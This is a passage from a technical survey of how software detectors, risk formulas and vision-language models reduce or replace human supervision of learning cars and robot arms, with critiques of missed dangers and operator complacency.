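The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road. AGSA's was about 20% lower than with constant human watching, and the students found AGSA less stressful. The lower safety cost is better evidence than a fall in human control alone, because it measures harm. But the delays particularly handicapped people who had to notice danger and react by themselves, and PVP completed more than 80% of its test drives in its own experiments. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AGSA would be safer than an attentive supervisor with good controls. Xue and colleagues also don't separate accidents caused by a missing request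 from those caused by bad driving after a request.

AGSA corrects false alarms more easily than missed dangers. The person judges a situation only when the software requests help, so a missed danger produces no direct feedback. The gating network can still learn about missed dangers from a model of the person's preferences, but Xue and colleagues found that this model generalises poorly to the agent's own driving.

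Participants could also pause the simulator, but a real car at 36 km/h would travel 27 metres during the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

### Combining several warning signs

Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, try to detect danger from several signs at once. Their system, RAIL, measures how far the car strays from its planned curve, how soon it would hit something and how unusual its laser scanner readings are. Each sign has a value between 0 and 1, and the computer combines them:

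risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 × path)(1 − 0.4 × collision)(1 − 0.3 × scanner)

If the collision sign is 0.9 and the others are 0.1, the risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.64 × 0.97, or about 0.40. When the risk exceeds 0.3, RAIL mixes a protective action, such as braking, into the agent's action, so it does more than call for help. A person can override it at any time. The weights leave a small gap, because the risk can reach 0.3 but not exceed it when the scanner readings are the only sign of trouble.

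RAIL learns which protective action to use by checking whether a takeover follows within a set time. A danger that both the software and the supervisor miss would therefore count as a success.

In MetaDrive, RAIL averaged 29.07 safety violations over 30,000 training steps, compared with 30.05 for HACO and 29.84 for HAIM-DRL. Results varied by about 11 violations from run to run, so these differences are too small to show that RAIL is safer. The HACO average is identical to the one Huang and colleagues had already published, which suggests that it didn't come from new runs.

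RAIL did better than HAIM-DRL when the researchers interfered with the car. When they made the scanner report an obstacle that wasn't there, people took over in 3% of drives with RAIL and 17% with HAIM-DRL. RAIL also reduced collisions and road departures from 20% of drives to 11%. When they tampered with the steering and pedal commands, it reduced takeovers from 74% to 37% and accidents from 65% to 34%. Accidents fell along with takeovers, so the software didn't save labour by ignoring danger, but a third of the drives with tampered commands still ended in an accident.

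### Letting software make the correction

*UniIntervene* concentrates on robot arms that are stuck, because the study considers slow, unproductive practice a larger drain on operators than catastrophic failure. A network estimates the robot's progress V on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then compares the last eight changes in V with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − change in V, i steps ago)

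If V has stayed at 0.2 for eight steps, the risk is 0.8 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.02. Any risk of zero or more triggers a recovery. If V has been rising by 0.01 per step, the risk is negative and the robot carries on. It would carry on even if it were bending the pins of a memory module, unless the damage lowered V.

When the robot needs to recover, the software searches the 120 to 240 earlier examples stored for each task for the most similar situation. Each example includes a later state in which the robot had made good progress, and a separate policy steers the arm towards that state. Much like SafeExplorer's recovery controller, the software needs no human action at that moment.

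On five tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the average success rate from 81% to 88%. On recorded data from two tasks, UniIntervene's detector had an F1 score of 0.88. This score combines the share of cases the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If the two shares are equal, the detector misses about 120 cases in 1,000. A program had labelled these cases as stalls or losses of progress, so the score doesn't measure how many dangers the detector misses. A person remains responsible for unsafe and unfamiliar situations.

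UniIntervene's detector and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns. *UniIntervene++* replaces them with a scheduler that keeps learning alongside the robot. It chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that returns the arm to the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that assembles movements for the task from estimated object positions. The scheduler receives the task reward, minus a penalty for using either kind of help. The robot also periodically works without automated help, which gives the scheduler data on how much the robot has improved. These periods get longer after repeated successes and shorter after safety failures.

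The table shows averages over five tasks. AutoSERL, another automated method, derives its guidance and recoveries from a single demonstration.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

With UniIntervene++, the robot needed about as much help as with HIL-SERL, but almost all of it came from software. People and software together controlled 56% of the steps, close to the share people controlled with HIL-SERL. Much of the benefit depends on the program written for each task. In a follow-up test on two tasks, the robot never succeeded at either without that program, so some of the operator's work has moved to whoever prepares it.

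The size of the saving also depends on how readily the operator intervenes. For a robot wiping a whiteboard with HIL-SERL, the same laboratory reported a 30.5% share of human control in its first study and 63.1% in its second. UniIntervene's share was 10.9% in both. Neither study counted damage or near misses, and the reward for UniIntervene++'s scheduler does not penalize hard contact.

### Vision-language models as supervisors

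A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can describe a scene without training for that task. *Found-RL* uses such models to supply the actions that a human expert would otherwise demonstrate to a driving agent. These models could cover a wider range of situations than a detector trained on one operator's takeovers. But if a model took one second to respond, a car at 36 km/h would travel ten metres before the correction began.

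*Body and Soul* (2026) describes a slower kind of supervision for a robot that has finished training. When the robot gets stuck, a vision-language model first rewords the instruction, for example to "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board". If the robot then has two confirmed failures at the same stage, such as two missed grasps, the model can take control for a limited time. It can take over sooner if the robot drops an object or moves unsafely. Waiting for two failures is reasonable for missed grasps, but a supervisor has to stop a catastrophic action the first time.

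### New situations

Like HIRL's Road Runner blocker, software trained on past interventions is likely to be least reliable in the new situations that exploration produces. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 dangerous proposals in the earlier example are of familiar kinds, and the software catches 99% of those but only half of the other 100. It would then miss 9 familiar dangers and 50 new ones, though a test on familiar data would still show 99% recall.

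The software could estimate its uncertainty and call a person when it is unsure. Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to judge difficult cases. If the software referred 95 of the 100 new dangers to an attentive person who caught them all, total misses would fall from 59 to about 12. But an exploring agent also reaches many new situations that are harmless, and the software would call the person for these too. Xue and colleagues' example shows the opposite problem, a dangerous situation in which uncertainty is low.

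WHIRL uses uncertainty differently, giving the model's score less weight in training when its five predictors disagree. At a disagreement of 0.06, the score has about 5% of its full weight. This protects the robot from bad predictions, but it also weakens the warning about takeovers in unfamiliar situations, and WHIRL doesn't call the operator when this happens.

Another reply is to keep collecting human labels as the agent changes. This works well for dangers that someone notices, but missed dangers are hard to find. If the software misses 10 dangerous actions in 100,000 steps, a person who reviews a random 1% of the steps has about a 10% chance of finding any of them. Reviewing every crash and near miss would be more efficient, but the label would come only after the crash or near miss.

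The remaining reply is to let a person override the software, as RAIL, UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ do. This is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on the software recognising its own mistakes. But someone has to keep watching, so a fall in human control from 54% to 0.8% doesn't mean an equal fall in working time. In UniIntervene++'s longest task, the person controlled the arm for about 24 seconds of a 131-minute training run. People monitor reliable automation less carefully, and the few remaining takeovers were mainly for unsafe states early in training.

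Software with 99% recall misses ten of every 1,000 dangers. If an alert person catches nine of those ten, one gets through. If the person has stopped paying close attention and catches only half, five get through. A robot arm with a force limit may survive all five, but a car in traffic may not.
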